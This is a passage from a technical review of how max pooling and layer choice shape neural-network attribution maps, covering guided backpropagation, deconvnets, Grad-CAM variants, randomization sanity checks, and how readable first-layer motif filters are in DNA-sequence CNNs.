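Nie and colleagues then added max pooling after the ReLU. The maximum of each window is usually positive, because it is zero only if the whole window is zero. With four independent responses that are each positive half the time, the maximum is positive in 15 of 16 windows. The switches therefore carry much of the ReLU mask, and with it the image, into the deconvnet's backward pass.

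A small example shows how far this goes. Two patches, A = (3, 0) and B = (0, 2), share a pooling window, and every weight vᵢⱼ is 1:

| Filter | Response to A | Response to B | Winner after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | A |
| (1, −1) | 3 | −2 | A |
| (−1, 1) | −3 | 2 | B |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | −2 | A (tie at zero, first position) |

Adding up the filters that each method sends to each patch gives:

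| Method | At A = (3, 0) | At B = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation, no pooling | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Deconvnet, no pooling | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Deconvnet, max pooling | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation, max pooling | (2, 0) | (−1, 1) |

With pooling, the deconvnet's sums lean towards the right patches but do not match them. The filter (1, 1) responds positively to B, but pooling discards that response because the one to A is larger. For the filter (−1, −1), pooling selects the response to A even though it is not positive. Nie and colleagues say that both kinds of error prevent the deconvnet from ever recovering the image perfectly, and suggest that they cause the texture-like patterns in its images. Their derivation assumes that pooling selects a response if and only if it is positive. This is a rough approximation, since a window often contains several positive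 responses and pooling selects only one.

The deconvnet's two sums also cancel each other. The switches assign each filter to exactly one patch per window, and random filters average to zero, so the reconstruction loses whatever the patches in a window have in common. In this simple network, the switches should therefore recover edges better than uniform areas.

### Experiments with random and trained networks

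Nie and colleagues tested the theory on a photograph of a tabby cat, using 256 random filters of 7 × 7 pixels. Only guided backpropagation showed the cat. When they added a max pooling layer, the deconvnet showed it too, but the saliency map was still noise. In VGG-16 with random weights, both guided backpropagation and the deconvnet reproduced the fine details of the photograph.

With a trained VGG-16, guided backpropagation showed only parts of the image, because trained filters do not respond to patches without the patterns they detect. To find out which layers cause this, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights up to a certain layer and left the rest random. As more convolutional layers had trained weights, more of the background disappeared from the images. Using trained instead of random weights in the fully connected layers hardly changed the images, although the class scores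 depend on those layers.

Across 10,000 images, the maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much more with the gradient than with the other two methods. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The saliency map changed a lot, but the images from the other two methods hardly changed. This test is less conclusive, because a tiny change to the input can alter a saliency map even if the predicted class stays the same.

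Their theory is weaker for trained networks than for random ones. They observe that two units in the first fully connected layer have similar distributions of weights, and infer that signals from both would produce nearly the same image. But two units can have the same distribution of weights with the large weights on different inputs. The experiments are better evidence that the images depend little on the class.

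Nie and colleagues also found that pooling leaves the gradient's behaviour unchanged. This is compatible with the pooling noise that Muzellec and colleagues measured, because the two results concern different properties. Nie and colleagues asked whether one can recognize the image in the map of a random network, and did not measure spatial frequencies. In their three-layer network, the random weights of the fully connected layer send unrelated signals to neighbouring positions, so the gradient already has about equal power at all frequencies and max pooling has no smooth signal to break up. In a deep network, the convolutions above a pooling layer partly smooth the gradient, and pooling can make it uneven again.

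### Choosing a different unit

In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) had already questioned whether such images describe the unit the user selects. They recorded the switches and ReLU masks for one image in AlexNet, then started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, or from a random positive mixture of all units. The resulting images barely differed, especially for deep layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the recorded information to the phases of a Fourier transform, which determine where the waves in an image line up. Randomizing the strength of each wave while keeping the phases leaves the edges of the original image visible.

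They also tested eight backward rules, combining four treatments of the ReLU with two of max pooling. One pooling rule used the switches, and the other put every value at the centre of its window. Removing negative signals at the ReLUs was necessary for clear edges, while the switches made the images only slightly clearer. Guided backpropagation's ReLU rule gave a recognizable image even with every value at the centre. Max pooling is therefore one source of the recovered detail, and a network without it can produce equally misleading images.

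The switches still contain more information about the image than the masks do. When Mahendran and Vedaldi trained decoders to reconstruct images, the error was 36% lower with switches alone than with masks alone, and using both reduced it by a further 15%. A trained decoder can evidently use the positions better than a fixed backward rule does.

Sharpness did not help to locate objects either. On 4,276 photographs, Mahendran and Vedaldi passed the maps to an algorithm that separates an object from its background, and measured how well the result overlapped with the true outline:

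| Starting map (AlexNet) | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Saliency map | 57.1% |
| Guided backpropagation's ReLU rule | 55.6% |
| Deconvnet | 48.3% |
| The same blob for every photograph | 46.3% |

Mahendran and Vedaldi found that even saliency maps changed little when a different unit was selected, whereas Nie and colleagues found large changes. The results may differ because Mahendran and Vedaldi looked at which regions stood out, while Nie and colleagues measured the distance between maps pixel by pixel. The values and signs of individual pixels can change completely while the same object stays highlighted.

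### Randomizing the weights

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the learned ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomizing a network's layers one after another from the top down and comparing each new map with the original. They also trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained one.

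Saliency maps changed substantially in both tests, as did the maps from Grad-CAM, which weights the last feature maps by their average gradients. In the first test, guided backpropagation's maps did not change on any of the networks. For X-ray images of hands, its maps from a trained network and from one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable. Adebayo and colleagues compare guided backpropagation to an edge detector, which needs neither a model nor training data.

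The maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients still looked like the original maps after several stages of randomization, but the rank correlation of their signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately. The visible shape came largely from multiplying by the input.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a bug in the code behind these results. The bug kept guided backpropagation's maps identical even when the early layers changed, so it may have exaggerated the X-ray result. The main finding held in their own tests, where the maps stayed the same when they randomized the last layer of VGG-16. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) repeats the original conclusion that guided backpropagation is independent of the model's parameters. That conclusion is too strong, since Nie and colleagues found that randomizing only the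 first convolutional layer blurred the method's images.

Sixt and colleagues also showed that several other methods ignore the later layers, including LRP rules that follow only positive contributions. The cause is repeated mixing of relevance between units. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. Relevance of (1, 0) at the top becomes (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48), then (0.504, 0.496). Starting from (0, 1) gives almost the same result after three layers. Negative contributions can prevent this convergence, and both DeepLIFT and basic LRP passed the test. Sixt and colleagues reject an earlier explanation that the other methods fail because they lack ReLU masks and pooling switches, so adding switches would not fix the problem. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*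 (2021) likewise reports that DeepLIFT and all the tested methods that leave the gradient unmodified respond to randomized weights.

### Objections to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. If an image contains a single centred object, a trained and a random network may both highlight it. They placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only objects from the espresso's group. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs in a random network but only the espresso in the trained one, so the method passed the sanity check. This shows that its maps can reflect what a network has learned to ignore, but not that they distinguish between classes. Objects from the baboon's group never determined the label, so the network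 could discard them whatever class it was scoring.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticize using the test to rank methods. They prove that maps of pure noise get nearly ideal scores on a common similarity measure, because two unrelated noise maps have almost nothing in common. The test therefore favours noisy methods such as the gradient. Randomizing the top layers also leaves the activations below them unchanged, and large activations will probably still contribute most to the output. If so, the maps from before and after randomization should be somewhat similar. In VGG-16, LRP maps kept the outlines of a fish and a face after Binder and colleagues randomized all the layers above the twelfth. They had distributed relevance at the pooling layers in proportion to squared activations, so image structure can persist even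 without winner-take-all switches.

Binder and colleagues also blurred the highest-scored patches of 1,000 photographs. By this measure of faithfulness, guided backpropagation and several LRP rules clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. They conclude that randomization tests can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass them.

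A map can score high in such an occlusion test even if it ignores the class. Sixt and colleagues note that the usual image datasets show only one class of object per picture, so a method can do well by finding the object. When they gave VGG-16 a picture of a cat and a dog, the LRP rule that follows only positive contributions produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

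## How pooling changes what the first filters learn

Attribution maps explain one prediction at a time. Researchers also examine a network's filters to learn what it can detect in any input. First-layer filters are the easiest to interpret because their weights apply directly to the input. A large max pooling window after them can make them even easier to interpret, though it makes the output harder to trace. The main evidence for this comes from networks that analyse DNA.

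DNA is a string of four kinds of nucleotide, written A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors regulate genes by binding to short patterns in this string, called motifs. A network usually receives each letter as four numbers, with a 1 for that letter and 0 for the other three, so a filter that spans 19 letters has 19 × 4 weights. If the filter has learned a whole motif, a biologist can look it up in a database and name the protein that binds there. Many researchers assumed that first-layer filters learn motifs, but in the few studies that checked filters against a database, fewer than half of the filters matched a known motif. *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks* (Koo and Eddy, 2019) tested whether the size of the pooling window affects whether first-layer filters learn whole motifs.

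### An experiment with planted motifs

Koo and Eddy generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters and planted one to five motifs in each, drawn from the known motifs of 12 transcription factors. The network had to predict which factors' motifs were present in each sequence. Because Koo and Eddy had planted the motifs, they knew which patterns the filters ought to contain.

The network had 30 filters of width 19, a max pooling layer, 128 filters of width 5, a second max pooling layer and a fully connected layer. Koo and Eddy varied the first pooling window and adjusted the second so that the two sizes always multiplied to 100, which kept the number of weights the same. A first window of size 1 means no pooling between the two convolutional layers.

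To find the pattern a filter had learned, they ran it over the test sequences, cut out the stretches it responded to most strongly, aligned them and counted the letters at each position. They then searched for the pattern in JASPAR, a public database of motifs, and counted a match as relevant if the motif belonged to one of the 12 planted factors. They measured accuracy by AU-ROC, the probability that the network scores a random sequence with the motif higher than a random one without it (0.5 if the network is guessing).

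| First window | Second window | AU-ROC | Filters matching any known motif | Filters matching a relevant motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.972 | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 25 | 0.955 | 45.3% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.964 | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| 25 | 4 | 0.973 | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.958 | 88.7% | 88.0% |

Window size had little effect on accuracy but a very large effect on the filters. The two most accurate networks in the table are the one with almost no relevant filters and the one with the most, so accuracy does not indicate whether a network's filters are readable.

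The table also shows that a database match can be misleading. Without pooling, 24% of the filters matched a known motif, but almost none of those motifs had been planted. With real DNA, where the true motifs are unknown, such matches could easily be mistaken for discoveries.

### Assembling a motif from its parts

A network with unreadable first filters can still classify well if deeper layers put the motifs together. Koo and Eddy illustrate this with two filters that have each learned a fragment, GTG and CAC. Three different patterns contain both fragments, and only the position of GTG relative to CAC tells them apart. (N stands for any letter.)

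| Pattern | Start of GTG relative to CAC | Windows of 3 | Windows of 20: chance that both fall in the same window |
|---|---|---|---|
| CACGTG | 3 letters later | next window | 85% |
| GTGCAC | 3 letters earlier | previous window | 85% |
| CACNNNGTG | 6 letters later | two windows later | 70% |

With windows of 3, a second-layer filter that reads three neighbouring pooled values can recognize each pattern by the order and spacing of the two responses. With windows of 20, both fragments usually fall in the same window, so the second layer receives one high value from each filter for all three patterns. (The percentages assume that a pattern is equally likely to start anywhere in a window.)

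Small windows also leave some ambiguity about spacing. In CACNGTG, the fragments CAC and GTG start four letters apart, which can put them one or two windows apart, so a second-layer filter for CACGTG may also respond to CACNGTG. Koo and Eddy note that a network can overcome this by learning more of each pattern in the first layer or using additional filters.

In Koo and Eddy's explanation of the table, training changes a filter only as long as the change reduces the error. If the second layer can put fragments in the right order, the error becomes small while the first-layer filters still contain only fragments, and no gradient remains to extend them. If large pooling windows hide the order, the network cannot distinguish the motifs by their fragments, so the error stays high and the gradient keeps changing the first-layer filters until they contain whole motifs. Koo and Eddy call the first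 outcome a distributed representation and the second a localist one.

The researchers also looked for the whole motifs in the deeper layers and found them in the last layer before the large pooling window. In the network without pooling between its convolutional layers, 84.7% of the second-layer filters matched a relevant motif. When they inserted another convolutional layer before the first pooling step, 89.1% of the third-layer filters matched, but only 0.6% of the second-layer filters and none of the first-layer filters did.

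The loss of position that makes an output hard to trace also makes it easier to say what a single filter detects. With a first window of 2 or 4, whole motifs form above a pooling layer, where a filter's weights on the input depend on which position held the maximum in each window, whereas with a window of 25 they form below the pooling layer, where the weights are fixed. A high pooled value then means that a particular motif is present somewhere in a stretch of DNA, although later layers do not receive its exact position.

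### Varying the filters and the stride

Koo and Eddy trained several other versions to test this explanation:

| First filter width | First window | Stride of the window | Second filter width | AU-ROC | Relevant matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.966 | 0.7% |
| 19 | 50 | 2 | 5 | 0.921 | 89.3% |
| 19 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.969 | 74.7% |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.954 | 3.3% |
| 9 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 0.958 | 98.0% |
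| 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.968 | 0.0% |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 0.648 | 0.0% |

In the last row, the network classifies badly because filters of width 3 are too short for most of the motifs, and a pooling window of 50 prevents the second layer from combining the fragments. With a window of 2, a network with filters of the same width reaches an AU-ROC of 0.968. Filters of width 9 are long enough to work with large windows, although they capture only part of the longest motifs.

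The second row shows the effect of losing position separately from the effect of shrinking the map. A window of 50 that moves two positions at a time produces as many pooled values as a window of 2 with the same stride. Most filters still learned whole motifs, because each value could have come from any of 50 positions.

In the third row the pooling window is small, but each second-layer filter covers only one pooled position at a time, so it cannot put neighbouring fragments in order. Three quarters of the first-layer filters still matched relevant motifs. Large pooling windows are therefore only one way to get readable filters. Any design that keeps later layers from assembling the fragments should have a similar effect.

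With a pooling window of 25, increasing the number of first-layer filters from 30 to 120 lowered the share that matched relevant motifs from 98.0% to 88.7%. Koo and Eddy suggest that the filters with the most favorable random starting weights learn the motifs first, after which the error is too small to train the rest. Several filters may also learn the same motif, and how many do is a poor guide to the motif's importance.

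### Tests on other data

Koo and Eddy repeated the experiment with real human DNA in stretches of 1,000 letters, using measurements of where the same 12 factors bind:

| First window | AU-ROC | Filters matching any known motif | Filters matching a relevant motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.918 | 22.7% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0.907 | 75.3% | 50.7% |
| 10 | 0.903 | 92.0% | 75.3% |
| 25 | 0.903 | 93.3% | 74.7% |
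| 100 | 0.889 | 87.3% | 74.0% |

The pattern is the same for real DNA, though less sharp. Some filters counted as irrelevant may have learned real motifs of other proteins that bind nearby. Large windows slightly reduce accuracy here, probably because real DNA contains many more patterns than 30 whole-motif filters can cover, whereas fragments can be combined in many ways. With 120 filters, the network with a window of 25 reached 0.920. Koo and Eddy also report that its share of relevant matches rose to 88.7%, but their match rates for all the networks with extra filters are identical to those for the synthetic data, including the error margins. This looks like a copying mistake, so the rise is doubtful.

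Zeng, Park and Nakai (2021), in *Characterizing Promoter and Enhancer Sequences by a Deep Learning Method*, trained the same series of networks to distinguish promoters, the DNA regions where the copying of a gene into RNA begins, from enhancers, regions that increase this copying from a distance. Accuracy depended little on the window. On the larger of two datasets, AU-ROC ranged only from 0.898 to 0.917, with the best result at a window of 10. Zeng and colleagues suggest that medium windows help the network capture motifs, but their experiment does not support this explanation because they did not compare the filters with known motifs.

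*DeepGeSeq* (Li, 2026) tests whether a network uses its readable filters. Li planted four motifs in random sequences and trained a network with 20 filters of width 30 and a pooling window of 30. The network reached an AU-ROC of 0.993, and its first-layer filters reproduced all four motifs, one of them twice. Gradient-based scores showed that these filters contributed most to the predictions for the corresponding motifs. Li did not train a version with small pooling windows, so the filters' readability may be partly due to their width or the ease of the task.

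The finding may not extend to images. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict how neurons in the visual cortex respond to photographs. When they removed the max pooling after the first layer, the first-layer filters became smoother and the predictions slightly worse, though a smoother filter does not necessarily contain a whole feature. Koo and Eddy point out that the lowest-level features of a photograph are edges and textures, while the informative shapes appear in higher layers. In DNA, the motifs are low-level features, short enough to fit into a single filter.

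### Readable filters without large windows

Large windows also hide the distances between whole motifs, which can matter when two transcription factors act together. Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, look for such pairs with attention, a type of layer that relates distant positions. They kept the pooling window at four or less so that the attention layer would get accurate positions. In their first set of simulated sequences, the motifs of an interacting pair lie 8 to 15 letters apart, so a window of 25 would often merge them into one pooled position. But small windows can leave the first filters with fragments of motifs, which makes it harder to tell which two motifs interact. They also evaluate filters preloaded with known motifs, an approach from the earlier model TIANA that makes it easier to match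 filters to motifs.

Koo and Ploenzke (2021), in *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, got readable filters with small pooling windows by replacing the ReLU after the first layer with the exponential function. They kept ReLUs in the other layers. Suppose a filter responds to a motif with 5 and to random DNA with 1. ReLU outputs 5 and 1, while the exponential outputs about 148 and 2.7. If the response to random DNA rose to 4, the exponential would turn it into about 55, and the later layers would have trouble correcting such strong noise. Training therefore favours filters that respond strongly to a motif and weakly to everything else.

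On Koo and Eddy's synthetic task, with an exponential activation function, 94% of the filters matched relevant motifs in a network with a first pooling window of 2, and 95% did in a deeper network with four convolutional layers and small pooling windows. On real DNA, the share in a larger version of the deep network was 58% with the exponential and 1% with ReLU. Classification accuracy was about the same with either function.

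Koo and Ploenzke suspect that, for the filters to learn motifs, the activation function has to keep weak responses low and then rise sharply. Steepness alone is not enough, since a ReLU with a slope of 400 made the filters no more readable than an ordinary ReLU did. The filters did learn motifs when Koo and Ploenzke reshaped ReLU and two other functions to resemble the exponential over the usual range of responses.

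Other designs restrict the filters more directly. In *ExplaiNN* (2023), each filter has its own small network, and the model adds up these networks' outputs only at the end, so no later layer can assemble fragments from different filters in detail. It also uses exponential activations and a pooling window of 7. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with no pooling between the filters and the attention layers above them. Training adds a penalty whenever two filters respond to overlapping stretches of DNA and both have non-zero weights on the shared letters. This discourages the network from splitting a motif among several filters. On binding data for the factor FOXA2, four of the motifs from its filters most closely matched a relevant known motif, compared with two for an ordinary convolutional network.

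The review *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) concludes that first-layer filters do not reliably learn motifs unless the design strongly favours it, for instance through large pooling windows or highly nonlinear activations. Koo is also an author of the review, so it does not independently confirm his earlier experiments. Tseng and colleagues provide more independent evidence that ordinary networks spread motifs over several filters, but they did not vary the pooling window.

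### Readable filters and attribution scores

An attribution map doesn't depend on readable filters, because it combines the effects of all layers. If the first layer detects CAC and GTG separately and the second layer joins them, a map for one sequence can still highlight all of CACGTG. But each map covers only one sequence, so researchers have to cluster high-scoring stretches from many maps to find recurring motifs. Tseng and colleagues found that this procedure recovered many relevant motifs, along with many duplicates and irrelevant patterns. Inspecting the filters shows which patterns a network can detect, but not how it combines them or how much weight it gives them.

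Koo and Ploenzke tested whether networks with readable filters also have better attribution maps. They planted motifs at known positions and measured how well the attribution scores separated the letters of relevant motifs from all other letters. Networks with exponential activations did better with every attribution method tested, including in silico mutagenesis, which replaces each letter in turn and reruns the network. The improvement is therefore not limited to methods that use gradients. Some of it may come from the exponential itself rather than from better filters, because the exponential makes the output most sensitive where a filter already responds strongly.

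The evidence for large pooling windows is weaker. Koo and Ploenzke compared a shallow network with a window of 50 to a deeper one with small windows. With most activation functions, the shallow network's maps had fewer high scores on irrelevant letters but missed slightly more of the planted motifs. The networks also differed in depth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of window size.

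In *Designing Interpretable Convolution-Based Hybrid Networks for Genomics*, Ghotra, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran similar tests on networks with attention or recurrent layers (which process a sequence step by step) above the convolutions. With a first pooling window of 24, the filters learned whole motifs with either ReLU or an exponential activation, and switching to the exponential improved the saliency maps only slightly. With a first window of 4, the exponential clearly improved both the filters and the maps. The exponential therefore helped most where ReLU had produced fragments, which fits the idea that whole-motif filters lead to better maps. Ghotra and colleagues suggest that a network built from fragments may compute a less smooth function, with noisier gradients. But their main large-window and small-window versions also differed in the number of convolutional layers, so pooling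 may not be the only cause.

Large windows can also make a map worse directly. If a window of 50 contains two copies of a motif, a filter that detects the motif passes no gradient to the weaker copy. This could be one reason the shallow network's maps missed some of the planted motifs.

Gradients for DNA have another source of noise that pooling doesn't remove. The four numbers at each position always add up to 1, so the network never trains on inputs where all four rise together. The gradient still has a component in that direction, and its value is largely arbitrary. If the gradients for A, C, G and T are 3, 2, 2 and 1, subtracting their mean leaves 1, 0, 0 and −1, which reflects only the effect of swapping one letter for another. Nagai and colleagues report that corrections of this kind reduce the noise. They add that a network can make good predictions for new sequences and still have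 unstable gradients if its output changes abruptly between similar sequences.

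## How the effect differs between architectures

The number and placement of max pooling layers vary between networks, and so does how far credit for an output can shift when a different activation in a pooling window becomes the largest. Networks without max pooling still shrink their feature maps, usually with strided convolutions, which compute each output from the same positions for every input.

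### From five pooling layers to none

| Network | Max pooling layers | What else shrinks the map |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3 | First convolution, stride 4 |
| VGG-16 | 5 | Nothing |
| ResNet-50, original | 1 | First convolution and the start of three later stages, stride 2 |
| ResNet-50 V2, Keras library | 1, plus 3 with windows of one value | First convolution and the end of three stages, stride 2 |
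| DenseNet-121 | 1 | First convolution, stride 2, and three average pooling layers |
| U-Net | 4 on the longest route, 0 on the shortest | Nothing |
| ConvNeXt | 0 | One convolution of stride 4 and three of stride 2 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 0 | One convolution of stride 16 |

ResNet-50's only max pooling layer works on a map whose adjacent positions are two pixels apart in the input image. Each pooling window is three positions wide, so when a different position in the window becomes the maximum, the location to which the output is traced moves by at most four pixels horizontally or vertically. The same change moves it by up to 16 pixels in VGG-16's last pooling layer and up to 32 in AlexNet's.

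The strides after ResNet-50's pooling layer also discard values. In the original version, both branches of a block that shrinks the map begin with a 1 × 1 convolution of stride 2. These filters read only one position in every 2 × 2 square, so the other three quarters of the map have no influence on the output and receive no gradient. PyTorch's version moves the stride in one branch to a 3 × 3 convolution, which reads every position. The Keras library's V2 network has three additional layers labelled as max pooling, but their windows contain only one value, so they act as plain strides.

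DenseNet's average pooling layers divide the gradient equally within each window, so its only switches are in the max pooling layer near the input. U-Net, which labels every pixel of an image, copies feature maps from its shrinking half directly to its enlarging half. Each output pixel therefore depends on the input through several routes, and the shortest crosses no pooling layer.

ConvNeXt and ViT have no max-pooling switches, but ViT's attention layers also select positions. Each layer computes a weighted average over all patches, with softmax weights that depend on the image. The gradient passes through these weights as well as through the averaged values. So the route from input to output can depend on the input even without max pooling.

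Attribution research in 2026 covers networks with and without max pooling. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* tests VGG16, ResNet50, ConvNeXt and ViT. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) uses VGG11, ResNet18, ConvNeXt and Swin, a vision transformer that merges neighbouring patches in stages. Max pooling therefore still matters to researchers in this field, though their choice of test networks doesn't reliably show what companies deploy.

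### How Grad-CAM avoids most pooling layers

A backward trace doesn't have to reach the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop at the last convolutional layer. If Aₖ(i) is the value of feature map k at position i, S the class score and Z the number of positions, the method computes one weight per map,

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i)

and then the attribution map

L(i) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i) )

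In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM gives the class activation map of Zhou and colleagues, apart from the ReLU and a constant factor. Grad-CAM also works on other networks without retraining. Adapting VGG-16 for class activation maps raised its classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%, an increase that Grad-CAM avoids.

VGG-16 has one max pooling layer after its last convolutional layer, but the pooling switches don't affect the weights αₖ. Suppose the pooled map is (3, 2), with gradients of 4 and 2. If it came from (1, 3, 2, 0), the gradient below the pooling layer is (0, 4, 2, 0). If it came from (3, 1, 0, 2), the gradient is (4, 0, 0, 2). The mean is 1.5 either way, because max pooling passes the whole gradient down and the switches change only its position.

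With one map and the first arrangement, Grad-CAM gives 1.5 · (1, 3, 2, 0) = (1.5, 4.5, 3, 0), so even the discarded 1 gets credit. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each value by the gradient at its own position, which gives (0, 12, 4, 0) and makes the switches visible again. The two methods give the same result on the last maps of a ResNet. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) points out that those maps feed directly into global average pooling, so the gradient is the same at every position.

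Stopping early produces a coarse map. At VGG-16's last convolutional layer, the map has 14 × 14 cells, one for every 16 × 16 pixels. After VGG-16's last pooling layer, or at the end of ResNet-50, it has 7 × 7 cells, one for every 32 × 32 pixels. Bilinear interpolation enlarges the map to 224 × 224 and makes it look smooth, but adds no information. The enlarged map also doesn't show how much of the image affects each cell. A cell in the 14 × 14 map can respond to a region 196 pixels wide, so the features that activate it may lie well outside its own square.

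When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to train a segmentation network, it missed thin bicycles, which they attribute to the maps' 14 × 14 grid. To recover detail, they enlarge the map and multiply it by the output of guided backpropagation. Viewers correctly identified which of two objects was being visualized in 61% of cases with the combined images, against 44% with guided backpropagation alone. Abhishek and Kamath (2022) note in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* that the combination inherits the weaknesses of guided backpropagation. The combined image depends on the class mainly through the coarse map, and much of its fine detail is structure recovered from the input image.

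### Which layer to explain

A finer map requires an earlier layer. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate when this is worthwhile by counting the cells that an object covers. An object that fills a fraction ρ of the image covers about

n = ρ · H · W

cells of a map with H rows and W columns. They recommend adding a finer layer if n is below about four, which in a 7 × 7 map corresponds to an object of 64 × 64 pixels. Their geometric argument for this threshold is loose, since a square only one cell wide already contains the centre of a cell. The measurements are more convincing. They tested whether the highest point of a map fell inside the object, using EfficientNet, a convolutional network without max pooling between its layers. Combining a fine map with the coarse one raised the success rate by 21 percentage points for objects that covered less than 5% of a photograph, but by only 1 point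 for those that covered more than 35%.

In brain scans, pituitary tumours covered an average of 0.9 cells of the last map, and Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of cases. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method reached 7.3% with the same layer and 27.7% with a 30 × 30 map added. The number of cells does not fully explain the results, because gliomas and meningiomas, two other tumour types, covered 2.5 and 3.0 cells, yet Grad-CAM's success rates were 9% and 47%. The network may recognize gliomas partly by the swelling around them. If so, a faithful map should highlight tissue outside the tumour.

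Removing a late pooling layer is another way to get a finer map. Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's last pooling layer and everything above it, leaving a 13 × 13 map, then added a convolutional layer and global average pooling. They found that higher resolution at this point improved localization.

Grad-CAM works less well when applied to an earlier layer. Selvaraju and colleagues show examples in which its maps get worse at shallower layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps change little between adjacent layers but sharply where the resolution changes, and they fail to locate the object in the earlier stages. Strided convolutions produce those changes in resolution, so max pooling cannot be the only cause of the worse maps.

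Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, provide measurements. They weighted each feature map by how the class probability changed when they showed or hid the parts of the image where that map was active. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score:

| Width of the map | VGG-16 | Max pooling layers above | ResNet-50 | Max pooling layers above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
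| 7 | – | – | 0.33 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 28 | 0.39 | 2 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 56 | 0.34 | 3 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 112 | 0.29 | 4 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 224 | 0.26 | 5 | – | – |

Between widths of 14 and 112, the score falls by 0.13 in VGG-16 and by 0.17 in ResNet-50, although the trace crosses three max pooling layers in VGG-16 and only one in ResNet-50. The weights don't come from gradients, so pooling noise doesn't cause the decline. More likely, the score falls because early filters respond to simple patterns all over the image, so a single weight per filter cannot separate the object from the background.

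Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Relevance-CAM*, blame noisy gradients for poor maps at intermediate layers and take the weights from LRP instead. They kept the highest-scored half of the pixels and measured the average drop in the class probability, so lower numbers are better:

| Weights | VGG-16, 7 × 7 | VGG-16, 28 × 28 | ResNet-50, 7 × 7 | ResNet-50, 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (gradients) | 23% | 85% | 23% | 75% |
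| Score-CAM (masking) | 21% | 76% | 22% | 57% |
| Relevance-CAM (LRP) | 22% | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Noisy gradients cannot explain all of this, because Score-CAM uses no gradients and also gets much worse. Lee and colleagues conclude that the intermediate layers of VGG-16 extract less information about the class. Depth could explain this, since the 28 × 28 maps come after 7 convolutional layers in VGG-16 and after 22 in ResNet-50. *MalariAI* (2026) also reports an effect of depth. Of two layers with the same 4 × 4 resolution, only the deeper one located cells in blood smears clearly better than chance.

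Combining layers usually works better than choosing one. In *GAM* (2021), the best maps for DenseNet-201 came from combining its last two layers. Englebert and colleagues start from the coarse map and refine it one resolution at a time. At each step, they divide every value of the finer map by the mean of its block, then multiply by the enlarged coarse map. If the coarse value is 1 and the finer values in a 2 × 2 block are 3, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 1 and the refined values are again 3, 1, 0 and 0. Apart from the smoothing in the enlargement, this is proportional sharing within a window. The refinement raised the score from 0.42 to 0.46 for VGG-16 and from 0.33 to 0.39 for ResNet-50.

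### One pooling step in text networks

The text classifiers of Jacovi and colleagues are the easiest to trace because each filter has a single switch, which points to a readable phrase. But knowing which phrase a filter selected doesn't always reveal what the filter detected. In a classifier of Yelp reviews, about 83% of one filter's strong responses were to phrases such as "was super intriguing", and the rest were to phrases that began with "go wrong". Phrases with "go wrong" counted as evidence for a positive review because Yelp users mostly write "can't go wrong". The word "can't" falls outside the filter's three-word window, so an explanation that shows only the selected phrase looks absurd.

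The selected phrases also don't show which words kept other phrases from being selected. One filter in the model of product reviews gave "is extremely useful" a score of 9.5 but "is not useful" only 2.86, because "not" contributed −3.4. Max pooling will often select another phrase over such a low-scoring one, so the trace omits "not" even though it affected the prediction by keeping the score low. Jacovi and colleagues find these cases by looking for low-scoring phrases that differ from a high-scoring one by one word.

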